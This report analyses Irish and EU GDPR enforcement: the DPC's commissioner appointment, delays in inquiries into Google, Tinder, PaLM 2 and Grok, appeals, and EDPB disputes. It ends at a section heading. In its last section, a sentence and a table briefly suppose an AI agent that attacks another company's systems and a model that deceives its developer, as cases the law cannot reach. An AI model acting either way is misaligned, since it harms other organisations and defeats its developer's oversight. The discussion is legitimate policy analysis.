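In September 2025, the argument about independence turned to the appointment of a new commissioner. The Government of Ireland's *Minister Jim O'Callaghan announces appointment of a third Commissioner for Data Protection* (2025) named Niamh Sweeney, who would serve alongside Des Hogan and Dale Sunderland for five years from 13 October. She had worked in public policy at Meta for at least six years, as head of public policy for Facebook in Ireland and later for WhatsApp, and had also worked for the payments company Stripe. noyb said that Europe now had "a US big tech lobbyist policing US big tech".

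The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to the European Commission in October that Ireland had not done enough to protect independence and impartiality in the selection. The council also objected that the selection panel had no technical experts, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ICCL complains to EU about DPC appointment* (2025). Another candidate had complained separately that a panel member had worked as a lawyer for technology companies, according to the Irish Examiner's *'Outrage' as former tech giant lobbyist appointed to Data Protection Commission*.

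The justice department replied that it was "fully satisfied" with the appointment (Irish Examiner, *Department 'fully satisfied' with appointment of ex-Meta lobbyist to Data Protection Commission*). Although the DPC regulates on behalf of the whole EU, a European Commission spokesperson told RTÉ that the Commission was "not empowered to take action" on such appointments. The spokesperson also said that commissioners must have the necessary qualifications and experience.

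Max Schrems challenged Niamh Sweeney's appointment to Ireland's Data Protection Commission at a conference in Washington in 2026, and Sweeney answered questions about criticism of it in a separate session the next day (Bracy, 2026, *New Irish Data Protection Commissioner Niamh Sweeney addresses scrutiny over her appointment*).

The complaints about the panel deserve a proper answer whatever kind of commissioner Sweeney turns out to be. Her knowledge of how Meta works could help the DPC question the company, but she may also have to judge policies she once defended. The DPC could reduce that worry by announcing which Meta cases she will stay out of.

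Her record so far gives little support to either side. The DPC let Meta start training on public posts in May 2025, five months before she arrived, so critics can't attribute that decision to her. It took its firmest position on AI, against training on private messages, in December 2026, more than a year after she arrived. But she is one of three commissioners, and Meta may not have been among the unnamed companies involved.

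## How long do cross-border cases take?

Critics fault the DPC for slowness as much as for a lack of independence, and slowness is easier to measure. The inquiries into Google and Tinder, two large cross-border cases described below, both ended in 2026 after more than six and a half years. Most complaints from individuals end sooner, usually in a settlement. The long inquiries matter more for AI because the DPC uses them to decide whether a company trained a model lawfully.

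### The queue at the end of 2025

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) reported that it had 87 statutory inquiries open at the end of 2025, 53 of them cross-border. Statutory inquiries are its formal investigations and can end in large fines. The DPC made ten final decisions that year. Seven went through the Article 60 procedure for cross-border cases, and only one of those seven came from a large-scale inquiry, into TikTok's transfers of data to China. The other six dealt with individual complaints, such as one from a Yahoo user whose emails the company had deleted after a year of inactivity.

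Complaints form a separate queue. Since May 2018 the DPC has been the lead authority for 1,927 cross-border complaints and has concluded 1,519 of them, which leaves 408. In 2025 it concluded 208, 43% more than in 2024, but it received 315, so the backlog grew by about 107, or roughly a third. At the 2025 rate, the DPC would need about two years to clear the 408, assuming it received no new complaints.

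The same calculation gives a more alarming result for inquiries. At seven decisions a year, 53 inquiries would take seven and a half years. This estimate is crude because the seven decisions range from a €530 million fine to a reprimand over one person's data, and because it ignores work in progress. In 2025 the DPC issued 88 provisional decisions in cross-border cases, each setting out proposed findings for the company to answer, and many of those should become final fairly soon. Provisional decisions outnumbered open cross-border inquiries, so the two figures can't refer to the same set of cases. The provisional decisions show that many cases are moving, but not whether the biggest ones are.

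Europe-wide figures are also hard to interpret. Rijo reports 414 new cross-border cases and 572 final decisions for 2025, but a good part of those decisions may be amicable settlements, in which no authority ruled on whether the company broke the law. The DPC alone sent 163 settlements through the same procedure that year. Regulators may therefore not be ruling on cases faster than they arrive, even though final decisions outnumbered new cases.

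### How long individual cases have taken

The table below sets the DPC's cross-border cases beside three purely Irish ones, in which it did not have to consult any other authority.

| Case | Inquiry opened | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, advertising | August 2018 | €310 million fine, October 2024 | 6 years 2 months |
| Tinder, copies of users' data | January 2020 | €11 million fine, November 2026 | 6 years 10 months |
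| Google, location data | February 2020 | €403 million fine, September 2026 | 6 years 7 months |
| Microsoft, one user's request for data | May 2023 | Reprimand and order, September 2025 | 2 years 3 months |
| Tullamore hospital, ransomware (Irish only) | October 2019 | €300,000 fine, June 2026 | 6 years 8 months |
| Health service, paper records (Irish only) | May 2024 | €645,000 fine, August 2026 | 2 years 3 months |
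| Children's Health Ireland, medical records (Irish only) | August 2025 | Decision announced October 2026 | 1 year 1 month |

The Google case began with complaints made as far back as 2018, according to The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026). The DPC announced its inquiry on 4 February 2020. It would examine whether Google had a valid legal basis for using people's location and whether it was open with them about it, according to The Star's *Ireland launches inquiry into Google's processing of location data* (2020). In September 2026, the DPC found breaches in three services, including the Location History feature that maps where people have been with their phones, according to Fortune's *Google fined €403 million by EU over location data privacy violations* (2026). The decision covers only the period from May 2018 to February 2020. Google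 replied that the case was about "historical policies that have since been updated", and that it had been changing them since 2019.

Tinder's case was much simpler, but the inquiry still lasted almost seven years. The app presented its Download My Data tool as a way for users to get a copy of their data. The tool left out some categories of data without telling them, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Irish Data Protection Commission fines MTCH EUR 11 million* (2026). MTCH, the company behind the app, has three months to comply with the law.

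A complainant's wait starts before the inquiry does. The Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry into Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited* (2025) records that the Microsoft user in the table had asked for their data in August 2020, so they waited five years for a decision. Someone else asked Meta in 2018 for data in internal databases that its download tools did not reach. The GDPR normally gives a company one month to answer such a request. Meta refused, and the DPC sent it a preliminary draft decision in October 2025. Two months later Meta challenged the draft in the High Court.

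These durations probably overstate how long a new inquiry will take. MLex's *Irish privacy watchdog seeks to finalize 'legacy' cases in 2026, commissioner says* reported that the DPC wanted to finish its old cases in 2026, and a regulator closing its oldest cases will report long durations. The two Irish inquiries that opened after 2023 moved much faster. But no large cross-border inquiry opened since 2023 is among the finished cases, so it is too early to tell whether large cross-border inquiries have also sped up.

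### The inquiries into Google's PaLM 2 and Grok

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) has two formal inquiries into how companies trained AI models. The first, announced on 12 September 2024, concerns whether Google carried out any data protection impact assessment the law required before it used Europeans' personal data to develop PaLM 2, a large language model (Data Protection Commission, 2024).

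The PaLM 2 inquiry appears to be still open. The DPC's 2025 annual report did not list it among the large cross-border inquiries that reached a key stage that year. When the DPC fined Google in September 2026, it said three other investigations involving the company were under way. It did not name them, but the PaLM 2 inquiry is probably one of them.

In April 2025 the DPC opened a second, broader inquiry, into the use of European X users' public posts to develop the Grok models. The DPC is examining whether the training was lawful, whether it was compatible with the purpose for which X had collected the posts, and whether X told people enough about it. The 2024 court settlement left these questions open. By the end of 2025 X had answered several rounds of written questions and the DPC was still gathering information. If the inquiry takes as long as the one into Google's location data, it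 will end in late 2031.

AI companies replace their models much faster than that. Google released PaLM 2 in May 2023. GZERO Media's *Ireland sniffs around Google's AI models* (2024) points out that it had largely been replaced by Gemini, which came out that December, nine months before the DPC opened its inquiry. Grok 3 came out in February 2025 and Grok 4 in July, and the Grok inquiry began between the two releases. A developer that released a new model every seven months, the gap between PaLM 2 and Gemini, would release about eleven during the location inquiry.

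A late decision can still matter if it also applies to newer models. Google would lose very little if the DPC ordered it to delete PaLM 2. But if the DPC found that X had no legal basis for training on public posts, the finding would also apply to every later Grok model trained in the same way, and other developers would have to take it into account. The Grok inquiry is therefore the more important of the two, even though it started later and has more to decide. By the time it ends, millions of people's posts may have gone into several more generations of models.

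The Data Protection Commission (DPC) can influence a company before issuing a decision. It has obtained informal changes much sooner, and in late 2026 it needed only weeks to get several companies to drop plans to train on private messages, according to its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026).

### Why inquiries take so long

Procedure is part of the reason cases take so long. Rijo notes that the GDPR left hearings, deadlines and access to case files to national law. In a typical large Irish inquiry, the DPC sends the company a notice, puts several rounds of questions to it, writes a preliminary draft and invites the company to respond. The DPC sends the draft to the other authorities only after these steps. A regulator that can fine a company up to 4% of its turnover has to give it a fair hearing, or a court may overturn the decision. Disputes between authorities can add months, though LinkedIn's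 case had none and still took six years.

The Irish-only cases suggest that the cross-border procedure isn't the main cause of delay. The inquiry into the ransomware attack on Tullamore hospital involved one public body and no foreign regulators, yet it took about as long as the inquiry into Google. The DPC opened it in October 2019 and completed its investigation reports in March 2021. The hospital's operator did not receive a draft decision until December 2025, almost five years later. The final decision followed six months after that, according to the Data Protection Commission (2026).

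That gap suggests a bottleneck in turning finished investigations into decisions. One case can't prove this, but later events are consistent with it. The DPC had a single commissioner until early 2024 and has had three since October 2025. Several of the oldest cases ended in the year after the third commissioner arrived.

The DPC is also small for its workload. It had 295 staff at the end of 2025 and a budget of €29.12 million, about €1 million more than in 2024. In 2025, besides running inquiries, its staff handled 6,521 data breach notifications and 1,015 requests for help from other European regulators, and commented on more than 77 pieces of proposed Irish legislation.

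New cases at the DPC rose by 45% in 2025, to 16,160, while its funding rose by less than 4%. The case count includes requests for advice. The number of cases that went on to the complaint-handling process rose by 27%, to 3,385. The DPC attributes some of the extra work to people using AI chatbots to draft complaints, which are often long and sometimes invalid. Most of this work never reaches the three teams that run large-scale inquiries, and many of those inquiries were already years old when the surge came, so it can't directly explain why they take six years. It does compete with them for money, however.

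Companies also slow cases down. TikTok told the High Court that complying with the DPC's orders on China would cost it billions of dollars, which gives it good reason to contest each step. Some of the litigation is only about timing. Meta persuaded the High Court to pause its appeal against one DPC decision while an EU court considered a separate case about WhatsApp. The DPC challenged the pause and won in May 2025, when the Court of Appeal held that courts should grant such delays sparingly. Meta's challenge to the preliminary draft on the 2018 data request goes further, because it involves the courts before the DPC has decided anything.

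Inquiries also depend on what the company chooses to reveal. For most of the China inquiry, TikTok maintained that its staff in China could view European users' data remotely but that it stored none there. In April 2025, the month of the decision, it told the DPC that some data had in fact been on Chinese servers. The decision could not cover the storage, so the DPC opened a second inquiry in July and inspected TikTok's offices in November. The same thing could easily happen in an inquiry into an AI model, because the developer knows far more than any regulator about what is in its training data.

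### Fines imposed and fines collected

In 2025 the DPC imposed four fines worth €530.8 million in total, and collected €125,000.

The €125,000 came from the City of Dublin Education and Training Board, a public body that had exposed the data of about 13,000 people who had used its student grants website. It accepted the findings and apologised. The DPC decided on the fine in June, and a court confirmed it in December without opposition. The delay in collecting fines therefore comes from appeals, not from court confirmation itself. TikTok and Ireland's Department of Social Protection, whose fines together made up more than 99.9% of the year's total, both appealed.

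In June 2026, 14 months after the DPC's decision, the High Court ruled on part of TikTok's appeal. It upheld the DPC's findings and its right to fine the company, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026), a law firm's commentary. The judge left the amount for a later ruling and proposed to send the orders on data transfers back to the DPC, so TikTok did not yet know what it would have to pay or change. LinkedIn's appeal, which began in November 2024, is still at the stage of preliminary questions. The two fines total €840 million, about a fifth of the value of all fines the DPC has imposed since 2018.

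Tinder's owner went to court even faster. The Irish Times' *Tinder challenges €11m DPC fine in High Court* (2026) appeared on 16 November, three days after the DPC announced the fine.

None of this is really the DPC's fault, since companies are entitled to appeal and the courts set their own timetables. A company must still pay a fine that a court eventually confirms, but it keeps the use of the money for years while it appeals. This weakens the argument that the €4.04 billion total shows how tough the regulator is. A developer deciding whether to train on a doubtful dataset can easily discount a penalty that might fall due in the 2030s. An order to stop would be harder to ignore, but the TikTok case shows that a court can suspend those too.

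### The new deadlines

In 2025, the EU tried to speed up the slowest part of this process by adopting a procedural regulation, Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, which sets the first common time limits for GDPR investigations. Authorities will have 15 months to submit a draft decision, or 27 with the extension. Straightforward cases, which can follow a simpler procedure, have a 12-month limit. Authorities will also be able to close a complaint early if the company has fixed the problem and the complainant doesn't object.

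The regulation also requires the lead authority to send the other authorities an early summary of the key issues, so that they can raise disagreements before it has written a draft. It standardises the rights of companies and complainants to be heard and to see the file, which until now have varied from country to country.

If the longest limit, 27 months, had applied to the cases in the table, the DPC would have had to produce its draft on Google's location data by May 2022, and its draft on LinkedIn by November 2020 instead of July 2024. For PaLM 2, the 27 months run out in December 2026.

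But the new rules apply only to cases that start after 2 April 2027, so they don't cover any of the 53 cross-border inquiries open at the end of 2025, including the one into Grok and presumably the one into PaLM 2. Those inquiries might even slow down, because a regulator with legal deadlines only on its new cases will be tempted to move staff to them.

The deadlines do not come with extra staff. If the DPC had to meet the 27-month limit in 53 inquiries at once, it would need to complete about 24 draft decisions a year. That may be feasible for an office that issued 88 provisional decisions in 2025, but most of those were probably about single complaints. The DPC could also meet the deadlines in ways legislators did not intend, by opening fewer inquiries, narrowing each one, or settling more cases through informal supervision, which has no deadlines. The last option would add to the existing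 shift of AI cases towards private negotiation.

The effect of a fixed deadline depends largely on what happens when an authority misses it. Complainants can already sue an authority that fails to handle their complaint, and a deadline should make those cases easier to win. But the DPC opened its inquiry into Grok on its own initiative. In such an inquiry there may be no complainant who could sue, so the pressure would have to come from other authorities, the European Commission or the press.

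The regulation also does not change the appeals process. Even if the DPC had produced its LinkedIn draft on time, the company could still have spent years in the Irish courts. Companies will probably learn sooner whether the regulator thinks they broke the law, but fines and orders will often remain in dispute for as long as they do now.

### Are large cases slow under any regulator?

The DPC's defenders can point out that its pace is ordinary by the standard of the European Commission, which has far more people and decades of experience in taking on large companies. In November 2010 the Commission opened a competition case against Google for favouring its own shopping service in search results. It fined the company €2.42 billion in June 2017, six years and seven months later, which is as long as the DPC took on its case about Google's location data. The final appeal in the shopping case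 ended in September 2024.

Partly because such cases took so long, the EU wrote the Digital Markets Act, which gives the largest platforms a list of specific duties so that the Commission no longer has to prove harm to competition each time. Law Society of Ireland's *Google fined €890 million for DMA breaches* (2026) reports on two cases decided under that law, one of them again about Google favouring its own services in search. The Commission opened both in March 2024 and decided them 28 months later, in July 2026. That is more than double the law's 12-month target, but only about a third of the time the shopping case took. Clearer rules and a target seem to have helped a good deal, which is a hopeful sign for the new GDPR deadlines. The comparison isn't exact, because the Commission already knew Google's search business well from the earlier case.

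The French data protection authority fined Google €50 million only eight months after receiving complaints about advertising consent. The complaints behind the Irish location case also date from 2018, but the DPC did not decide that case until more than seven and a half years after the French decision. The French regulator had an easier task because it looked mainly at what people saw when they set up an Android phone, which it could check without asking Google. It also did not have to share a draft decision with other authorities, because Google had no lead authority at the time.

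The defence is partly right. A large, contested case against a company with good lawyers will probably take two or three years under any regulator, and sometimes much longer. But the defence doesn't explain why a finished investigation into a hospital's computers waited almost five years for a draft, or why it took nearly seven years to decide that Tinder's download tool left things out. It is also weaker for PaLM 2 than for Grok. Whether Google assessed the risks before it trained PaLM 2 is a fairly narrow question, and the DPC should be able to answer most of it from Google's own documents.

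## What happens when national authorities disagree?

The French authority could decide Google's case alone, but a lead authority has to submit its draft decision to the other authorities, which can object. If it rejects their objections, the European Data Protection Board settles the dispute. Between 2020 and 2023, the Board made eight drafts from the Irish authority stricter, which added at least €1.7 billion in fines. None of the Board's published binding decisions concerns the training of an AI model.

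### Three routes to the Board

Under Article 64(2) of the GDPR, any national authority, the Board's chair or the European Commission can ask the Board for an opinion on a matter of general application or one that affects more than one country. The Board adopts the opinion by simple majority within eight weeks, or 14 if the subject is complex. These opinions are authoritative but not binding, as the law firm Matheson explains in *EDPB publishes its annual report for 2025*. If an authority ignores one, however, another authority or the Commission can ask the Board for a binding decision.

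Article 65 covers disputes over individual cases, including which authority should lead them. If the lead rejects an objection, it must refer the matter to the Board, which has one month to decide by a two-thirds majority of its members. The chair can add a second month for a complex case. If there is no two-thirds majority by then, the Board has two more weeks to decide by simple majority, and the chair breaks any tie. The national authorities may not issue their own decisions on the matter in the meantime. Once the Board has ruled, the lead has one month to adopt a final decision that follows the ruling. The DPC therefore issues the fine to a company in Dublin, even if the Board determined much of the decision.

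The procedure takes longer than these limits suggest, because they start to run only when the chair and the lead authority agree that the file is complete. In a dispute over a complaint against the Belgian broadcaster VRT, the Austrian authority objected to the Belgian draft on 22 September 2025 (European Data Protection Board, 2026). Collecting and translating documents and hearing both parties took until 31 March 2026. The Board ruled on 28 May, within its two-month limit but eight months after the objection.

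In an emergency, Article 66 allows any authority concerned to immediately impose provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months. If it wants lasting measures, it can ask the Board for an urgent binding decision, which the Board must adopt within two weeks by simple majority. An authority can also request such a decision without imposing measures itself if it believes the responsible authority has failed to act when people's rights urgently need protection.

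Urgent requests have had mixed results. After WhatsApp updated its privacy policy and terms of service in 2021, the Hamburg authority asked the Board on 7 June to order final measures across the EU, according to the legal news service JD Supra. SCL's *EDPB adopts urgent binding decision regarding Facebook Ireland case* reports that the Board found Hamburg had shown neither an infringement nor urgency. The Board told the DPC to carry out a statutory investigation instead.

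Norway had more success in 2023, after temporarily banning the way Meta used people's behaviour to target advertising. That October the Board instructed the DPC to take final measures against Meta within two weeks (European Data Protection Board, 2024). The Board had by then rejected Meta's legal basis for this advertising, so Norway did not have to prove the infringement without an earlier finding to rely on. An authority seeking an urgent order against AI training would be in Hamburg's position, because the Board has not yet found that any company's training broke the law.

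### The WhatsApp case

The best-documented dispute began with complaints from WhatsApp users and non-users. On 10 December 2018 the Data Protection Commission (2021) opened an inquiry into whether WhatsApp told both groups enough about what it did with their data, including what it shared with other Facebook companies. WhatsApp had data about non-users because its users could upload their phone's address book.

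The DPC sent its draft to the other authorities in December 2020, proposing a fine of between €30 million and €50 million. Eight of them objected, according to Rijo. The law firm DAC Beachcroft notes that they disagreed partly over whether the shortened codes WhatsApp had made from non-users' phone numbers were personal data. The DPC's draft did not treat them as personal data. A similar argument arose later over whether a model's weights can contain personal data.

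On 28 July 2021 the Board ruled that the codes were personal data. It also required the DPC to find further infringements and impose substantially higher fines, as PPC Land's *Europe's top court hands data controllers new weapon against privacy watchdogs* recounts. The DPC adopted its final decision on 20 August and announced it on 2 September, with fines of €225 million, at least four and a half times what it had proposed. The investigation had taken two years, and resolving the disagreement took another eight months.

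### How the Board changed Irish drafts

The European Data Protection Board's *Binding decision of the Board (Art. 65)* lists nine binding decisions from November 2020 to August 2023. Eight concerned Irish draft decisions, and one concerned a French draft decision about the hotel group Accor.

| Board's decision | Company and subject | The DPC's draft | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | Twitter, a data breach | Fine of €135,000 to €275,000 | €450,000 |
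| July 2021 | WhatsApp, transparency | Fine of €30 million to €50 million | More infringements; €225 million |
| July 2022 | Instagram, children's data | Accepted Meta's legal basis | Rejected the legal basis; €405 million |
| December 2022 (two decisions) | Facebook and Instagram, advertising | Accepted Meta's legal basis; up to €59 million for poor transparency | Rejected the legal basis; €390 million |
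| December 2022 | WhatsApp, legal basis for improving the service | Accepted the legal basis; no fine | Rejected the legal basis; €5.5 million |
| April 2023 | Facebook, data transfers to the US | Order to suspend transfers; no fine | €1.2 billion and a further order |
| August 2023 | TikTok, children's data | No finding of unfair design | Unfair design added; €345 million |

In the six cases that did not concern children's data, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) had proposed fines of at most €109 million and ended up imposing €1.82 billion. All eight cases together account for about €2.57 billion of the €4.04 billion in fines that the DPC had issued by the end of 2025. The €4.04 billion total is therefore weaker evidence that the DPC is tough, because nearly two-thirds of it comes from cases in which other authorities pushed for a stricter result.

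The largest disagreement over the law was in the advertising cases. Meta argued that personalised advertising was part of its contract with users, so it did not need their consent. According to The Irish Times (2023), the DPC's draft seemed to accept this, and regulators from nine countries, including Germany, Spain and Norway, challenged it. The Board rejected Meta's argument. Brito Bastos and Pałka approve of the result but think people could disagree on the question in good faith, so the DPC's defeat doesn't prove that it was protecting Meta.

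The fines are also an incomplete measure of these disputes. In the transfers case, the DPC had already proposed that Facebook suspend its data flows to the United States, which could have cost the company more than a fine. The Data Protection Commission (2023) announced the €1.2 billion fine that May, after the Board had insisted on one. The Board also rejected some objections. In the Twitter case, it declined to add infringements that several authorities wanted.

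The Irish Council for Civil Liberties calculated in *5 years GDPR crisis* (2023) that other authorities had overruled the DPC in 75% of its EU-level decisions. The sample is small, since the Board had ruled on only seven disputed Irish drafts by then, but it shows that objections were more than a formality.

### Why the disputes stopped

The Board then issued no binding decisions in 2024 or 2025. Yet the number of one-stop-shop procedures rose from 982 in 2024 to 1,299 in 2025, according to McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*. The Board interprets the absence of disputes as progress in building consensus.

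The Data Protection Commission (DPC) reports that its peers agreed to its April 2025 decision fining TikTok €530 million, and that nobody objected to its LinkedIn draft. Both were large cases that the authorities could easily have disputed. But the DPC had also adopted more of the Board's views. In LinkedIn's case, it rejected contract as a legal basis for targeted advertising, which it had accepted for Meta until the Board overruled it. Each binding decision settles a question the authorities might otherwise dispute. They have no such decision on AI training, so their agreement on advertising may not carry over.

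The lull is also partly due to a shortage of draft decisions in cases big enough to cause a dispute. The DPC finished only one large-scale cross-border inquiry in 2025, so a year without disputes is unsurprising. The rise in the number of procedures is only weak evidence against this, because many of them concern a single person's complaint.

The authorities may also be settling more disputes among themselves. In October 2023 the DPC circulated its draft decision on Google's location data. Three months later it had received four objections, including one to the size of the fine, according to LexisNexis' *Irish DPC's draft GDPR decision on Google location data* (2024). The Board issued no binding decision in 2024 or 2025, although the case had looked ready for it, and in September 2026 the DPC fined Google €403 million. Duball, in *Ireland's DPC fines Google 403M euros to close 2020 location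 data inquiry*, notes that the DPC did not immediately publish the full decision, so outsiders could not see how it had dealt with the objections. It most probably negotiated with the four authorities.

If so, avoiding the Board saved no time, because the Board would probably have settled the matter within a year. Google's case took 35 months to go from draft to fine, almost half its total length, while LinkedIn's took about three. Disagreement between authorities can therefore cause long delays even when no formal dispute appears in the statistics.

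Cooperation works better when it starts before the lead authority drafts its decision. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €825 million over automated decisions that cut drivers off from its platform. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions*, the case began in 2020 with a complaint to the French authority on behalf of more than 170 drivers. MLex's *Uber’s €825m GDPR fine follows cooperation between Dutch, French privacy watchdogs* (2026) reports that French officials helped with inspections and analysed evidence before they reviewed the Dutch draft. An authority that has helped build a case has less reason to object to the draft decision. The European Commission (2023) used similar reasoning when it proposed the procedural regulation, which will require lead authorities to seek comments early.

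The lull ended in May 2026 with a dispute between the Belgian and Austrian authorities. noyb had complained about VRT's cookie banner on behalf of an individual, as part of a campaign of hundreds of similar complaints. The Belgian authority wanted to dismiss the complaint as an abuse of the right to complain. It had reason to be cautious, because a Belgian court had quashed one of its earlier decisions for failing to find abuse in a very similar case. The European Data Protection Board (2026) sided with Austria, found no proof of abuse and told the Belgian authority to examine the complaint on its merits.

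The Belgian DPA lost but welcomed the legal certainty. Companies may be less pleased, and McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB Decision Opens Floodgates to Activist Driven Complaints* warns that any campaign group could copy noyb's method. The ruling matters for AI because noyb has filed complaints about both Grok and ChatGPT, and a lead authority would now find it hard to dismiss such complaints merely because a campaign group had organised them.

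### What the courts have decided

An authority that disagrees with the DPC can't simply use its own national courts to sue the company. Belgium's authority sued Facebook over its tracking of people's browsing, and Facebook argued that only the DPC could pursue it. In June 2021, the Court of Justice held in Facebook Belgium (C-645/19) that an authority other than the lead authority may go to court over cross-border processing only in specific circumstances. Rijo explains that the urgency procedure is one of them.

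The DPC went to court to limit the Board's power. When the Board overruled the DPC on Meta's advertising in December 2022, it also told the DPC to investigate whether Meta and WhatsApp were processing sensitive data. According to RTÉ, the DPC brought three actions in early 2023, arguing that the Board had no power to order a new investigation into matters the DPC had not examined. The Irish Times' *European court dismisses Irish watchdog’s case against EU data board* (2025) reports that the complaints dated from 2018.

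The EU's General Court dismissed all three actions on 29 January 2025. It held that an authority can object to gaps in the lead authority's investigation as well as to its conclusions, so the Board can order the lead to fill those gaps. Otherwise a lead authority could keep an awkward question from the Board by not investigating it. Brito Bastos and Pałka had argued in 2023 that the lead effectively defines the Board's role by defining the disagreement. The ruling reduces that control once a draft decision exists, but the lead still decides when to produce one.

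In 2026, companies gained a way to challenge the Board's decisions directly. *CJEU Opens Door to Direct Challenges against EDPB Decisions*, in the law journal eucrim, reports that WhatsApp had contested its €225 million fine in the Irish courts and had also asked the General Court to annul the Board's decision behind it. The General Court refused to hear the case in December 2022 because it regarded the Board's decision as an intermediate step. It said that WhatsApp could challenge only the DPC's final decision, in Ireland.

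On 10 February 2026 the Court of Justice reversed that order in WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board (C-97/23 P). According to its press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *GDPR* (2026), the Board's decision was its definitive position and bound the DPC without leaving it any discretion to change the result, so it directly changed WhatsApp's legal position. The court sent the case back to the General Court, which must now consider, more than seven years after the inquiry began, whether WhatsApp broke the law.

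The ruling should also allow actions by Meta and TikTok to proceed, according to LexisNexis' *EU Court of Justice opens direct actions before General Court* (2026). The ruling is fair to companies, which previously had no direct way to contest the findings that determined their fines. But a company can now fight a disputed decision in Dublin and Luxembourg at once, which gives the DPC another reason to settle objections privately. The Irish Times' *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data* (2026) reports that Google has already challenged its eight fines in the Irish High Court. If the authorities settled their differences without the Board, Google has no Board decision to challenge in Luxembourg.

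### The German attempt to stop Meta's AI training

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) sent its AI questions to the European Data Protection Board as a general request in September 2024 and has not referred a disputed AI case. The DPC never circulated a draft decision on Meta's training on public posts, so in May 2025 the other authorities had no draft to which they could formally object.

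Shortly before training was due to start on 27 May, the Hamburg authority, which supervises Meta's German office, opened an urgency procedure under Article 66. It sought to stop Meta for three months from using the data of people in Germany. The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia had meanwhile asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction. The court heard both sides and the Hamburg authority on 22 May and refused the injunction the next day.

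The Cologne court made only a preliminary assessment, as is usual in urgent proceedings. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in training AI and had no equally effective, less intrusive way to do it. In balancing that interest against users' rights, the court gave weight to Meta's plan to use only public posts, which search engines could find anyway, and to remove direct identifiers such as full names and email addresses. Users had known of the plan since 2024 and could object or make their posts private.

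The court recognised that the posts would contain sensitive data, which raised a harder question. The prohibition on processing it has an exception for information that people have made public themselves, and this covers users who post about themselves. For people mentioned in others' posts, the court drew on case law on search engines and held that the prohibition would take effect only once they asked for their data to be removed. This gives developers a way round the problem of mixed datasets, but it gives little protection to someone who doesn't know that a stranger has posted about their illness.

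The court also held that Meta was not breaching the Digital Markets Act's restrictions on combining data from different services, because it would not link a particular user's Facebook and Instagram data. The court noted that its view matched that of the DPC, which had taken no action against Meta. That overstates the DPC's position, since the DPC said it had not found the training compliant.

Hamburg's data protection authority dropped its procedure against Meta on 27 May, the day training began. It cited the Cologne judgment and the European authorities' plan to evaluate Meta's training together, and concluded that a separate German measure was the wrong way to settle a Europe-wide disagreement.

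Hamburg's decision not to ban the training was probably realistic. The judgment did not bind the Hamburg authority, but a ban issued days later would have faced an immediate challenge. It would also have expired within three months unless the Board found an infringement, and the Board had refused Hamburg in 2021. Hamburg had a stronger case for urgency this time, however, because data is hard to remove from a model once the model has been trained on it. The authorities chose a joint evaluation, which let the training go ahead while they continued to disagree about whether it was lawful.

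### How a dispute over Grok could unfold

The inquiry into Grok is most likely to produce the first binding decision on AI training, because the DPC will have to circulate a draft before it can decide the case. If the draft criticised X's notices but accepted legitimate interests as the basis for training on public posts, any authority concerned could object to the second conclusion within four weeks. If the draft ignored sensitive data, an authority could object to that too, and the Board could require the DPC to investigate further.

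The Board's answer would formally settle only X's case, but other authorities would probably follow it when they dealt with other developers. X could then challenge the Board's decision in Luxembourg and the DPC's in Dublin. If objections to the Grok draft took as long as those in Google's case, X would have almost three more years before a decision.

If the DPC deals with a company through supervision engagement instead, the other authorities could ask for a binding decision on the ground that the DPC is not following the Board's opinion on AI models. But the opinion leaves the assessment of each model to the national authority, so it would be hard to prove that the DPC had departed from it.

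People who think the GDPR is too strict also dislike this flexibility. *The EDPB's AI Opinion Shows the Need for GDPR Enforcement Reform* criticizes the opinion for listing measures developers could try without guaranteeing that any will be enough, and for leaving "any EU national enforcers" free to impose enormous fines. The complaint about uncertainty is justified, but the warning about fines applies mainly to companies such as DeepSeek that have no lead authority. If a developer has its main establishment in Ireland, the other authorities would have to wait for a draft decision they could object to, unless there was an emergency.

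Any authority could still ask the Board a narrower question under Article 64(2), such as whether legitimate interests can ever justify training on the public posts of people who don't use the service. The Board could answer by simple majority within 14 weeks, without waiting for the DPC to finish an inquiry.

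## Can data protection law reach risks that do not involve personal data?

The GDPR applies only to the processing of personal data, so its reach depends on how closely a harm is tied to information about particular people. Regulators can use it to act against sexualised images of a real person. They can deal with only part of the damage when an AI agent hacks another company, and with almost none of the risk from a model that deceives its own developer. Similarly, a ruling on Grok's training would decide what X may do with people's posts, but would not affect whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network.

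### A four-step test

Four questions help to show whether the GDPR can do anything about a harm:

1. Does the harmful activity involve processing personal data?
2. Who is the controller?
3. Which of the controller's duties has it breached?
4. Would the remedies available to an authority reduce the harm?

A data protection authority can win a case without considering whether the remedy will help. But every chatbot processes its users' account data and prompts, so a test of the law's reach based only on whether personal data is involved would cover nearly every harm a chatbot can cause.

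| Harm | Personal data? | Controller | Duty breached | Would the remedy help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on private messages | Yes | The developer | Legal basis; rules on sensitive data | Yes, if it comes before training |
| False statements about a person | Yes | The developer | Accuracy | Partly, by suppressing the statement |
| Sexualised images of real people | Yes | The company offering the tool | Legal basis; protection by design; impact assessment | Yes, if the authority can suspend the feature |
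| Help with biological weapons | Only the user's account and prompts | The developer, for that data | None that covers the dangerous answer | No |
| An agent that attacks other systems | Sometimes | The victim for its own records; probably the developer for anything it keeps | Security and notification; legal basis for copied data | Partly, by warning the people affected |
| A model that deceives its developer | Usually none | Usually none | Usually none | No |

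Training on private messages is the easiest case. The developer decides to use the messages, and the Data Protection Commission regards that as unlawful. If the developer promises not to train on them and keeps that promise, it protects even people who don't know that someone they write to uses an AI agent.

False statements are harder to correct. In March 2025, noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of a man after ChatGPT falsely said he had murdered two of his children. The answer also included true details about his family and home town. A filter on the man's name would not change the model, and might also block true statements about him or about someone else with the same name.

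### The Grok images

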